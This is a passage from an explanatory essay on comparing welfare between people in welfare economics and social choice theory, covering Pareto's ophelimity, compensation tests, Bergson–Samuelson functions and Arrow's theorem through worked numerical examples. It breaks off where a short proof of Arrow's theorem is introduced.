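# Comparing welfare between people, adding up utility, and choosing principles that a democratic society will accept

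## Why does a collective decision require comparing one person's welfare with another's?

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement about how one person fares compared with another, such as that one patient is worse off than another, or that a new road will benefit commuters more than it harms the people who live beside it. Parents, hospitals and governments make these judgements all the time. Welfare economics, which evaluates policies by their effects on people, relies on them for any question about distribution. They also matter in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn many people's preferences or interests into one decision. Since the 1930s, however, many economists have doubted that such comparisons have any scientific standing.

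### Three people and three options

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must together choose one of three options, and these numbers measure the welfare each would have.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

No switch between these options is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. If one option were a Pareto improvement on the others, the choice would be easy, and we could identify that option by asking each person separately. But going from Y to X helps Ann and Ben and harms Cal. Going from X to Z means Ann loses 3 while Ben and Cal gain 1 each. Going from Z to Y helps Cal and harms Ann and Ben.

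Most real decisions make some people better off and others worse off. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* gives an extreme case in which a policy makes a few very rich, self-centred people slightly richer and most other people much poorer. Because the rich would lose by going back, the old situation is not a Pareto improvement on the new one, and an economist who refuses to compare welfare between people has no grounds to object to the policy.

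So the group needs a rule for cases where some gain and others lose. Serious people have defended at least three rules, and each selects a different option here. If the group chooses the option with the largest total welfare, it gets X. If it chooses the option in which the worst-off person has the most welfare, it gets Y. If it votes on the options two at a time, it gets Z, because Ben and Cal prefer Z to X, and Ann and Ben prefer Z to Y.

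### What happens when Cal's numbers double

If we double Cal's numbers, Cal has 2 in X, 10 in Y and 4 in Z. Cal still likes Y best, then Z, then X, so every vote has the same result as before. But the totals are now 18 for X, 20 for Y and 18 for Z, so Y has gone from the lowest total to the highest.

Doubling the numbers for Cal's welfare could mean two things. Cal's life might go better than anyone had thought, in which case the total should change. Or someone might have started measuring Cal's welfare in smaller units, as when a carpenter switches from inches to centimetres. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has built a version of social choice theory that distinguishes the two by replacing the numbers with the properties they are supposed to represent. If only the unit has changed, a group that goes by totals has let an arbitrary choice of unit determine its policy. To rule that out, the group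 needs some reason to think that one unit on Cal's scale is worth the same as one unit on Ann's.

Each column of the table is a utility function, a numerical representation of a person's welfare or preferences. Here the numbers represent welfare, though in economics they more often represent preferences. The two can differ because people also want things that don't benefit them.

A utility function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the order of the options, so Cal's 1, 5 and 2 could just as well be 1, 500 and 2. It is cardinal if the numbers also represent the relative size of differences. On a cardinal reading, Cal gains four times as much from moving from X to Y as from moving from X to Z, and this remains true after the doubling (8 against 2). To illustrate what ordinal numbers leave out, Ng compares your present situation, the same situation plus a bite from a harmless ant, and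 a plunge into boiling water. Anyone can put these in order, but the second step down is also obviously far bigger than the first.

This is still a fact about one person, and cardinal numbers alone do not connect Cal's scale with Ann's. Two kinds of judgement would do so:

- A level comparison says that one person is better or worse off than another. "In X, Cal is worse off than Ben" is one.
- A unit comparison says that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. "Ann loses more from a move from X to Z than Ben gains" is one.

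The two are independent, as a different change to Cal's numbers shows. If we add 10 to each number instead of doubling it, Cal has 11, 15 and 12. Every total rises by 10, so X still has the largest. But Cal is no longer the worst-off person under any option. The lowest numbers are now 6 in X, 5 in Y and 7 in Z, so a group that chooses by the welfare of the worst off must switch from Y to Z. Adding a constant to one person's scale doesn't affect which option has the largest total, because that depends only on gains and losses. It can change which option is best for the worst off, because that depends on how people's levels of welfare compare.

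Lionel Robbins, the British economist who did most to turn the profession against comparing welfare between people, held in 1932 that no one can see into another person's mind, so such comparisons are impossible or at least unscientific. Ng thinks this confuses difficulty with impossibility. Most people would agree that your preference for the ant bite over the boiling water is at least a hundred times stronger than Ng's preference for no bite over a bite. That seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that no comparison makes sense. But it helps much less in comparing Ann, Ben and Cal, whose gains and losses are of similar size.

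### The rules stated exactly

W₁(x) is the first person's welfare in option x, W₂(x) is the second person's, and so on up to Wₙ(x). A social welfare functional is a rule that takes everyone's utility functions and returns one ranking of the options. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in 1970 to widen Kenneth Arrow's earlier framework, which used only each person's order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard formulas.

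The utilitarian sum ranks x at least as high as y when

W₁(x) + W₂(x) + … + Wₙ(x) ≥ W₁(y) + W₂(y) + … + Wₙ(y).

Maximin ranks x at least as high as y when

min[W₁(x), …, Wₙ(x)] ≥ min[W₁(y), …, Wₙ(y)].

Maximin can fail to favor a Pareto improvement. Suppose that Ann could have 9 in Y instead of 5, without making Ben or Cal worse off. The lowest number is 5 either way, so maximin ranks the two versions equally. Leximin avoids this problem. It also starts with the worst-off person, but if there is a tie it compares the next worst off, and so on until there is a difference. Here the difference is Ann's extra 4, at the third step, so leximin ranks the improved Y higher.

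Prioritarianism lies between the sum and leximin. It adds everyone up, but counts a gain for more the worse off the person who receives it. Formally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines it, the rule passes each person's lifetime well-being through a function g that is strictly increasing and strictly concave (it always rises, but ever more slowly) and ranks x at least as high as y when

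g(W₁(x)) + … + g(Wₙ(x)) ≥ g(W₁(y)) + … + g(Wₙ(y)).

A common choice for g is to raise welfare to a power r between 0 and 1, where a smaller r gives more weight to the worst off. X comes first when r = 0.8, and Z comes first when r = 0.6. When r = 0.5, which means adding up square roots, Y is slightly ahead of Z, at 6.708 to 6.706. So the three of them can't choose an option just by agreeing to give extra weight to the worse off, because somebody also has to specify how much.

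All of these rules rank options only by the welfare numbers. Welfarism, the view that this is the right way to rank them, is controversial. If two options both give (10, 6, 1), a welfarist must call them equally good, even if Cal does badly in one because of a poor harvest and in the other because Ann broke a promise. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend welfarism with the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that if one option is better for society than another, it should be better for at least one member of society. They argue that without this requirement, a society risks making gestures that help no one and may do harm. Liberty and autonomy still count on their view, but only for what they add to people's lives. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it benefits nobody will not accept the principle, and it is hard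 to see what a welfarist could say to change that person's mind.

### Whether comparison is strictly necessary

The group could vote, which led to Z without any comparison of welfare, but voting has two drawbacks. First, a vote counts how many people prefer an option, not how much each person gains or loses. If the choice were between X and Y alone, X would win, although Ben gains only 1 from it and Cal loses 4. Second, majority votes can form a cycle. If Ben and Cal each swapped their two lower options, Ben would rank Z, Y, X and Cal would rank Y, X, Z. X would then beat Z, Z would beat Y and Y would beat X, so there would be no winner.

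Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on people's rankings can avoid every defect on a short list that includes circular group rankings and dictatorship. Many of the founders of social choice theory concluded that any satisfactory collective choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, finds that this claim, read strictly, is false.

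One counterexample is relative utilitarianism. It rescales each person's welfare so that the person's worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and only then adds up:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.65 |

Z comes first, and it makes no difference if somebody doubles Cal's original numbers or adds 10 to them, because the rescaling undoes both.

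Under this method, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the group's decision. A fourth option, W, with welfare (5, 0, 1), is no better than Y for Ann and worse for the other two, so nobody would choose it. But adding W extends Ben's scale down to 0, which raises Ben's score for X from 0.5 to about 0.86. The total for X rises to 1.86 while the total for Z stays at 1.65, so the group switches from Z to X. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on information about those two.

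Specialists usually conclude that a society must either compare people's welfare or give up independence. Baccelli thinks this is the wrong distinction, because giving up independence is itself a way to allow comparisons. Relative utilitarianism compares Ann with Ben by how far up each person's range from worst to best an option falls. The Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a person's ranking, compares people's ranks (here Z gets 4 points, X 3 and Y 2). Baccelli therefore proposes instead that satisfactory social choice needs interpersonal comparisons either of welfare or of some other data about individuals.

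The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had earlier considered a similar claim and doubted that it was "very profound", since even the choice of a dictator involves comparing something. They have a point about the logic, but Baccelli's version seems more useful in practice. Ann, Ben and Cal can avoid saying whose welfare is higher or whose loss is greater, but they must still decide on what basis to compare Cal's claim with Ann's. Any formula they adopt will include such a basis, even if they haven't considered what it should be.

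### What the numbers are meant to measure

So far, Cal's 1 in X could mean almost anything. Cal might be in pain, want things that X does not provide, or have no friends. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare along these lines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the main objection to each kind.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick replied by imagining an experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You could, for example, have the experience of writing a great novel without writing one. Many people would not plug in, and they think their lives would go worse if they did.

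Desire theories hold that welfare is getting what you want. They explain why people are reluctant to enter the machine, since someone inside it who wants to write a novel does not write one. They also suited economists, who could not observe pleasure but could observe choices and infer preferences from them. But people can want very odd things. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about the alternatives, whose overriding wish is to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for the mathematician. Others take the case as proof that satisfying desires is not enough for welfare.

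Objective list theories say that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not those people enjoy or want them. A common objection is that these theories are élitist, because they let a theorist tell someone who feels wretched that they are doing well. A possible compromise is that knowledge and friendship benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

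How hard it is to compare people's welfare depends on the theory of welfare. Pleasure is the hardest to compare because only the person feeling it has access to it. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, one could treat everyone's most preferred option as equally good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would then count as equally well off when each gets what they want, and it is far from clear that this is fair to the modest eater. Resources and the things people are able to do are easier to compare, which is one attraction of objective measures.

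### A rule that people will not accept

Suppose the numbers in the table are right, everyone's scale lines up with everyone else's, and there is a convincing argument that leximin is the best rule. Then the group should choose Y. But Y is the worst of the three options for both Ann and Ben, and in a vote they could defeat it with either of the others. They might still accept leximin, as people sometimes accept principles that leave them worse off, but they might not. A dictator could ignore them and impose a ranking fixed in advance, but no one in a democratic society has that power. A principle there also needs endorsement, meaning that the people it is to govern accept it strongly enough to support it or comply with it. If the best principle does not have enough endorsement, the society may have to look for a second-best one, the best among those that do. Ann, Ben and Cal could not identify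 that principle from welfare comparisons alone, even if they had a perfect method of making them.

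## What was Pareto's ophelimity, and how far can it guide a society?

Long before Robbins, Vilfredo Pareto concluded that economists cannot add one person's satisfaction to another's. As a committed free trader in the early 1890s, he had originally wanted to prove mathematically that free competition serves society best. Mornati (2013), in *Autour de Pareto*, follows the proof through several versions, the last of which no longer supported his free-trade politics.

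### Ophelimity and utility

In the *Cours d'économie politique* of 1896–97, Pareto divided the everyday idea of usefulness into two concepts. Ophelimity is a thing's ability to satisfy a person's needs or desires. Utility, in Pareto's sense, is its ability to do people objective good, for instance to their health or intellectual development. Cigarettes have plenty of ophelimity for a smoker but probably negative utility. The reverse is true of cough medicine for a child who hates the taste. Ophelimity therefore fits with desire theories of welfare, and Pareto's utility with objective ones. A utility function might represent either concept, but it is distinct from both.

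Pareto uses only ophelimity in his economics of the social maximum and only utility in his sociology, where the meaning of "utility" also depends on a goal. In *Forma generale della società*, a chapter in a compendium of his sociology, he points out that if the goal is material prosperity, "useful" means roughly what it means in ordinary speech, but if the goal is perfect asceticism, it can mean the opposite.

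Pareto was already using the word "ophelimity" in the *Cours*, before he moved away from measurable satisfaction. Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, dates that move to December 1898, in a paper Pareto prepared for a student society in Lausanne. HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of this school of economics, is therefore unlikely to be right that he dropped "utility" because he thought the numbers represent only an order of preference.

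That paper started from the observation that people know whether a change leaves them more or less satisfied, but nobody can measure by how much. If Φ is a person's total ophelimity, an economist can therefore replace it with any function Ψ that rises when Φ rises and falls when Φ falls. Pareto later pictured a person's tastes as a book. Each page lists combinations of goods that the person finds equally good, and later pages list combinations that the person likes better. The page numbers can serve as an index of ophelimity. We could add Ann's page number to Ben's, but inserting blank pages in either book could change the total without changing either person's tastes.

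Historians disagree about how completely Pareto gave up measurement, and McLure (2003) argues that the new theory still contained cardinal restrictions. This dispute has limited bearing on questions of distribution, because cardinal numbers alone do not link one person's scale to another's. Pareto regarded different people's ophelimities as heterogeneous quantities that cannot be added together, like kilograms and hours. He made one exception in the *Cours*, where he accepted that in practice we can compare people who differ very little from an average type.

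### The proofs from 1894 to the *Manual*

Pareto's first proof, from 1894, concerned methods of production. He asked which production coefficients, meaning the amounts of labour, land and other inputs used to make one unit of a product, would give society the most ophelimity. To get a total, he expressed everything a person consumes as an amount of one good. If a kilogram of meat exchanges for two of wheat, somebody who eats one kilogram of each consumes the equivalent of three kilograms of wheat. Pareto added these amounts across the population and subtracted what people sacrifice to produce. The result is largest when the coefficients minimise the cost of production, as they do under free competition.

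He remarked that socialists could accept this theorem as readily as liberals, since it deals with production and not with who gets the product. In one of his examples total ophelimity is 100, of which Caius has 10 and the others together have 90. Suppose we want Caius to have 20. If we do it by changing the methods of production, the total might fall to 80, which leaves 60 for the others. If we leave production alone and transfer 10 to Caius, the others keep 80.

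The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that Pareto was adding up the ophelimities of different people, as he plainly does in the Caius example. He responded with a second proof, in which he considered each person separately. A small change in the method of production gives the first person a gain or loss worth λ₁ units of some good, the second a gain or loss worth λ₂, and so on. If every λ is positive, society should go further in the same direction. If some are negative but the sum is positive, those who gain can compensate those who lose and still have some of the good left over. Society should stop when the λs add up to zero.

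In 1902, and again in the *Manual of Political Economy* of 1906, Pareto wrote the stopping point as

δΦ₁/φ₁ₐ + δΦ₂/φ₂ₐ + … + δΦₙ/φₙₐ = 0.

Φ₁ is the first person's total ophelimity, and δΦ₁ is the change in it when the economy moves slightly in a way its constraints permit. φ₁ₐ is the first person's marginal ophelimity for good a, the extra ophelimity per unit from slightly more of that good. Dividing δΦ₁ by φ₁ₐ gives the amount of good a that would have changed the first person's ophelimity by the same amount. The remaining terms are the corresponding amounts for everyone else, up to person n.

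Let good a be bread. Suppose a change raises Ann's ophelimity by 6, on a scale where another loaf adds 2, and lowers Ben's by 40, on a scale where another loaf adds 10. Ann gains the equivalent of 3 loaves and Ben loses the equivalent of 4. The sum is −1, so Ann's gain is too small to compensate Ben. If somebody multiplies all of Ben's numbers by 100, the fraction becomes −4,000/1,000, and Ben still loses 4 loaves. The arbitrary unit cancels, which is why Pareto could add these quantities when he could not add ophelimities. (Money-metric utility, which states a person's welfare as an amount of money, is a later relative of this device.)

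Unfortunately, the importance of a loaf to each person also cancels out. A starving person has a very high marginal ophelimity for bread, so even a terrible loss to them may be equivalent to only a few loaves.

The *Manual* also defines society's maximum of ophelimity in words, as a position from which any small move would raise the ophelimity of some people and lower that of others. Economists now call such a position a Pareto optimum.

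In *A proposito del massimo di ofelimità dato dalla libera concorrenza*, the mathematician Gaetano Scorza objected mainly to how Pareto's argument treated large moves. Pareto had correctly proved that no sufficiently small move away from a competitive equilibrium can help everyone, but Scorza found an error in his extension of this claim to large moves. Scorza also used a sum of everyone's ophelimities as a mathematical tool, but warned that calling it the "total ophelimity" of a group would be a pure convention. The two men agreed on that point. McLure (2000), in *The Pareto-Scorza Polemic on Collective Economic Welfare*, rejects the common view that they were talking past each other, and finds no sign that Pareto later accepted Scorza's position.

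### Wicksell's criticism, and a problem with fixed costs

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made a different objection in 1897. He argued that total satisfaction might be higher at prices other than the competitive ones. Suppose a rich buyer purchases 10 units of a good from a poor seller, and the price rises by a small amount Δp. The buyer pays 10Δp more, which the seller receives. If a unit of payment is worth 1 to the buyer and 3 to the seller, total satisfaction changes by −10Δp + 30Δp = 20Δp, a gain. Wicksell found that this change is zero only in special cases, such as when all the traders own the same quantities of goods.

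As Mornati notes, this calculation skips the problem of comparability. It adds the buyer's satisfaction to the seller's, which Pareto had stopped doing. Wicksell's second point doesn't require adding satisfactions. Competition leads to one of infinitely many Pareto optima, and even a position in which one person owns nearly everything can be a Pareto optimum. HET Website quotes Wicksell as saying that once the maximum is defined in Pareto's way, it is "almost self-evident" that competition achieves it, but that this does not make the result satisfactory for society.

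Later economists proved that, under certain conditions, a competitive market can reach any Pareto optimum if the state first redistributes what people own. This result, called the second welfare theorem, makes it easier to separate efficiency from distribution, but it doesn't help the state decide how much each person should start with.

Pareto moved further from his starting point than Wicksell's criticism required. The maximum requires that total revenue equal total cost and that each price equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Consider a waterworks that costs £1,000 a year to maintain plus £1 for each unit of water. If it charges £1 a unit, it loses £1,000. If it charges more, some people will go without water that they value at more than the £1 it costs to supply. It can meet both conditions by charging every household a fixed fee to cover the £1,000 and selling water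 at £1 a unit. Pareto thought that a collectivist economy could do this and private firms could not. That seems too strong, since phone companies now do something similar. He also observed that a tyrant could reach the maximum by forcing people to trade as they would under competition. He concluded that we cannot use pure economics to choose between private property with free competition and collectivism.

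### The 1913 paper

*Forma generale della società* argues that society should keep making changes as long as they can benefit everyone. Once the economy reaches an optimum, where every further change helps some people and harms others, the economist should stop, and ethical or other non-economic considerations must settle whom to help and whom to harm. Governments constantly make such decisions. When they lock up a thief, they are judging that the benefit to honest people outweighs the thief's suffering. *Pareto on Pareto optimum* (2015) describes an economics textbook that gave equal importance to everyone's utility but supported jailing a lawbreaker as if the lawbreaker's utility were zero.

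In a four-page paper of 1913, later translated as *The community's utility maximum in sociology* (1992), Pareto tried to describe this kind of judgement with the same mathematics. Mornati sets out the steps:

1. Each citizen assigns a positive weight, α, to the gains and losses of every member of society, including the citizen's own. Pareto's example is a humanitarian who gives high weights to himself and to criminals, and a very low weight to the victims of crime.
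2. Each citizen multiplies everyone's change in utility by these weights and adds up the results. This gives one verdict per citizen, but the verdicts are still heterogeneous, because each citizen has used a private set of weights.
3. The government assigns a weight, β, to each citizen's verdict, with some objective in view, such as the prosperity of the community. A government that thinks prosperity requires punishing criminals will give a low β to humanitarians and criminals and a high β to victims.
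4. The government multiplies each verdict by its β and adds up the products.

Suppose there are two citizens, and a reform changes citizen 1's ophelimity by +2 and citizen 2's by −3. Citizen 1's weights are (1, 0.5), so citizen 1 cares half as much about citizen 2's changes as about citizen 1's own. Citizen 2's weights are (0.2, 1).

| Whose verdict | Citizen 1's gain, weighted | Citizen 2's loss, weighted | Verdict |
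|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Citizen 2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1 × (−3) = −3 | −2.6 |

The reform passes if 0.5β₁ − 2.6β₂ is greater than zero, that is, if the government weights citizen 1's verdict more than 5.2 times as heavily as citizen 2's.

We can also collect the terms by person. The total weight on citizen 1's change is M₁ = β₁ + 0.2β₂, and the total weight on citizen 2's change is M₂ = 0.5β₁ + β₂. Pareto's condition for the maximum is then

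M₁δΦ₁ + M₂δΦ₂ + … = 0.

This has the same form as the condition in the *Manual*, except that M₁ replaces 1/φ₁ₐ. The exchange rate between people comes from what each would accept in bread in the economic version, but from citizens' feelings about each other and the government's opinion of those feelings in the sociological version.

If a government sets β₁ equal to β₂ to stay neutral, what counts as equal depends on how citizens write down their weights. If each citizen's weights must add up to 1, citizen 1 has (2/3, 1/3) and citizen 2 has (1/6, 5/6), and the threshold rises from 5.2 to 6.5 even though neither citizen has changed their mind. The α weights also both convert between different people's scales and express how much each person matters, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone how much of a weight is conversion and how much is sympathy.

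Pomini (2016), in *Beyond Welfarism*, argues that Pareto's position escapes some of the usual criticisms of welfarism. One way it could do so is by letting the weights depend on what people have done. A citizen can then give less weight to a promise-breaker's gains, which the rules for Ann, Ben and Cal did not permit.

### The maximum for a community and the maximum of a community

The 1913 procedure weighs the members' utilities against each other and yields what Pareto called the maximum of utility *for* a community. The maximum of utility *of* a community treats the community as a unit with a good of its own, such as military power or survival. Economics has only the first kind, since Pareto thought that a community has no ophelimity. *Pareto on Pareto optimum* interprets the distinction as a division of labour in which economists are responsible for the first maximum and politicians for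 the second. This reading is too simple, because in sociology even the maximum for a community requires somebody to choose weights.

Population growth is Pareto's best example. A country that wants military and political power should let its population grow to a very high limit, beyond which the nation would become poorer. The limit is much lower if we ask what is best for the members, because we have to consider how each class shares in the extra power and how much it sacrifices for it. Workers who refuse to have children who would only add to the power and profits of the ruling classes are thinking about the maximum *for* the community. According to Pareto, the ruling classes often reply by confusing this with the maximum *of* the community, or by trying to persuade the workers that the sacrifice will benefit them indirectly, which he says is sometimes but not always true.

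In another example, a society must choose between being rich with very unequal incomes and being poor with nearly equal ones. Pareto thought the maximum of the community may be closer to the first and the maximum for the community closer to the second. He wrote "may" because the result depends on the weights. An admirer of the superman will give the lower classes a weight close to zero and choose the rich society, while a lover of equality will give them a high weight and choose the poor one. Pareto thought we have only sentiment to decide between them. He accepted that people can solve such problems once they choose a way to make utilities comparable, but said that arguing about them without one is pointless.

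### Robbins and Harrod

When Pareto reached the limits of economics, he continued as a sociologist. Robbins, in the 1930s, wanted economists to stop at those limits. He objected to the Cambridge tradition of Arthur Pigou, which assumed that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction and concluded that an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Robbins replied that no scientific fact supports the assumption of equal capacity. Choosing a social optimum is a value judgement, so in his view it lies outside economic science.

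Roy Harrod wrote in 1938 that if economists may never weigh one person's loss against another's gain, the economist as an adviser is "completely stultified". Almost every policy harms someone. Harrod pointed out that economists had long praised the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, although repeal harmed the landowners.

Robbins was still answering this in 1981. He would defend repeal by the general utility of wider markets and the greater liberty of choice that results, rather than by comparing the gains with the producers' losses, since such comparisons would be "highly conjectural". This is a respectable position, but it is a value judgement that the landowners had reason to reject.

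Ian Little argued in 1950 that when we say a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, we are making an ordinary empirical claim, not a value judgement. Abba Lerner had tried in 1944 to justify equal division without knowing anyone's capacity for satisfaction. Suppose two people share an income of 10, and one of them gets twice as much satisfaction as the other from any given income, but we don't know which. Let satisfaction be the square root of income for one and double that for the other. An equal split gives a total of 6.71. A split of 8 and 2 gives 7.07 if we happen to favour the right person and 5.66 if we favour the wrong one, for an average of 6.36. So when we don't know who gets more satisfaction, we should divide equally. But the argument still depends on a common scale on which one person's satisfaction is double the other's, which is what Robbins objected to.

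### Compensation tests

A group around the London School of Economics tried to keep Robbins's premise but avoid his conclusion. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. In John Hicks's version, a change is an improvement if the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to give it up. Hicks expected such a test to give the same answer whether "one is a liberal or a socialist". Pareto had used the same idea in 1894, when he added up the λs.

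Requiring only that the winners could compensate the losers brings back the value judgement. Suppose a reform gives a landlord £100 and costs a tenant £90. If the landlord pays the tenant £95, both are better off and the reform is a Pareto improvement, so we don't need a new test. If the landlord pays nothing, the reform still passes, and anyone who then recommends it is judging that the landlord's £100 matters more than the tenant's £90. For small changes, this amounts to using Pareto's weights with M₁ = 1/φ₁ₐ, where good a is money. If an extra pound is worth four times as much to the tenant as to the landlord, the test gives the tenant's welfare a quarter of the weight of the landlord's. Few people would choose those weights if asked directly. One defence is that most people will gain more than they lose over many reforms. That might be true, but it is a forecast, and it doesn't help people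 who keep losing.

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between two policies. Under the first, Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one bottle of wine. Under the second, Ann has one loaf and Ben has two bottles. Both like having more, but would much rather have one of each than two of the same thing.

When the second policy replaces the first, Ben gains a bottle and Ann loses a loaf. If Ben gave Ann nine tenths of a bottle, she would have a loaf and most of a bottle, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would have 1.1 bottles instead of 1. So the second policy passes Kaldor's test. But if the first policy were then restored, Ann would gain a loaf and could give Ben nine tenths of it. He would have a bottle and most of a loaf, which he prefers to two bottles, and she would have 1.1 loaves instead of 1. So by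 this test each policy is an improvement on the other.

Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This removes the contradiction by leaving the two policies unranked, so a government that must pick one still needs some other reason. The tenant can still lose £90 without compensation under either version of the test.

### The Bergson–Samuelson function

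Abram Bergson in 1938, and later Paul Samuelson, took a more candid approach. They agreed with Robbins that the choice of a social optimum is a value judgement, but thought that economists could take values from outside and work out what follows from them. Their tool is a social welfare function. In its usual form it is

W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where U₁ is a utility function that represents the first person's preferences, and W rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody else's falls. Every Pareto optimum is then a candidate, and the best is the one with the highest W.

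Bergson and Samuelson accepted that individual utilities are not comparable, yet they combined them in one formula, W. They could do this because the choice of W includes a comparison between people. Suppose W = U₁ + U₂, and the options are (3, 3) and (1, 6). The totals are 6 and 7, so the second option ranks higher. Since U₁ represents only an order of preference, we may replace it with its square. The options become (9, 3) and (1, 6), and adding now favours the first. To keep the original ranking, we have to change the function to √U₁ + U₂. Somebody has decided that the first person's fall from 3 to 1 matters less than the second person's rise from 3 to 6, and whoever writes down W must preserve that decision whichever numbers represent the utilities.

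The ethical assumptions here are explicit, so Robbins could hardly complain that they are being smuggled into science. But the function is only as good as the values put into it, and its form doesn't specify whose values to use. Pareto's 1913 paper did answer this, though not very democratically. Citizens supply the α weights, and the government decides how much each citizen's judgement counts. A Bergson–Samuelson function also covers only one set of people with one fixed set of preferences. It doesn't specify how the social ranking should change if Ann's tastes change, so a society needs a social welfare functional for that.

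## Which ways of ranking options does each kind of comparison permit?

A society's social welfare functional could be almost any rule for ranking options, such as adding up welfare, looking only at the worst-off member, or ordering the options alphabetically. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen narrowed the choice by stating conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. The result depends mostly on which comparisons between people the rule may use. This section follows Sen's version, in which utility functions represent welfare. Arrow's original used people's preferences about society, including their moral views.

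### Arrow's theorem

If there are at least two people and at least three options, no social welfare functional meets all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of utility functions.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone has more welfare in x than in y, x ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x and y depends only on the welfare people have in x and in y.
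- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose having more welfare in x than in y is always enough to rank x higher, whatever happens to everyone else.
- No comparisons: the ranking stays the same if we replace anybody's numbers with other numbers in the same order.

Arrow's own independence condition allowed only how people rank x and y to matter. Baccelli points out that this combines the third condition with the fifth. Separating them lets us compare people's welfare without giving up independence.

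Arrow defended independence with an example about bread and wine. Everyone accepts a distribution in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, but then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should make no difference. He accepted that this was a value judgement.

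Non-dictatorship is a very weak condition because it only forbids one person's ranking from always deciding. Ann is not a dictator just because she happens to agree with the group about everything, since the group might have decided differently if the others' welfare had been different. A rule that adds up the welfare of two people and ignores several million others also satisfies the condition, though Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, remarks that this is not much of an improvement on dictatorship. Treating people equally requires anonymity, the stronger condition that swapping people's welfare numbers makes an option neither better nor worse.

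Arrow distinguished dictatorship from what he called an imposed ranking in his 1950 paper on the theorem, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. A ranking is imposed if, for some pair of options x and y, society can never rank y above x, even when every member prefers y. One example is a religious code that forbids something regardless of what anyone wants. A ruler who enforces a fixed code therefore imposes a ranking. The ruler is a dictator in Arrow's sense only if society's ranking would follow the ruler's preferences whatever they were. Weak Pareto excludes imposed rankings.

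### Describing information by rescalings

If the unit of Cal's scale is arbitrary, changing it should not change what the group does. Social choice theorists generalise this idea. They describe what we know about people's welfare by listing the rescalings that would leave that knowledge unchanged, and they require a rule for ranking options to give the same ranking under all of them. The more we know, the fewer rescalings are on the list, and the more rules meet this requirement.

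The table combines results from Blackorby and Bossert and from d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985). Wᵢ is person i's welfare, φ is any strictly increasing function, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i on φ, a or b means that it may differ from person to person. All the rules listed satisfy independence and weak Pareto.

| Information | Permitted rescaling of Wᵢ | Rules it permits |
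|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(Wᵢ) | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢ + bᵢWᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Unit-comparable | aᵢ + bWᵢ | Dictatorship, the utilitarian sum, weighted sums |
| Level-comparable | φ(Wᵢ) | Dictatorship, maximin, leximin, other rules based on position |
| Fully comparable | a + bWᵢ | All of the above, and some mixtures |
| Fully comparable, with a meaningful zero | bWᵢ | All of the above, and prioritarianism when g is a power |

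With unit comparisons, we may add a different constant to each person's scale. This can change maximin's choice but not the sum's, as it did when Cal's numbers all rose by 10, so unit comparisons permit ranking by the sum but not by maximin. With level comparisons, we may change the scale in any way that preserves the order of the numbers, as long as we do the same to everyone. Suppose we replace all the numbers for Ann, Ben and Cal with their square roots. Their order stays the same, so maximin still picks Y. But the sum, which used to put X first and Y last, now puts Y first and X last.

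### Why cardinal numbers alone do not help

Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Sen proved in 1970 that adding this information does not remove Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare welfare between people.

Comparing the sizes of two steps, say from x to y and from y to z, takes at least three options, but independence lets us look at only two when we rank them. Say Ben has 3 in x and 5 in y. If we multiply his numbers by 50 and subtract 150, he has 0 in x and 100 in y. Such a rescaling can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. So if the rule must ignore these rescalings, only each person's order of x and y can matter, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

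For two people who are never indifferent, a proof close to Arrow's own is short:

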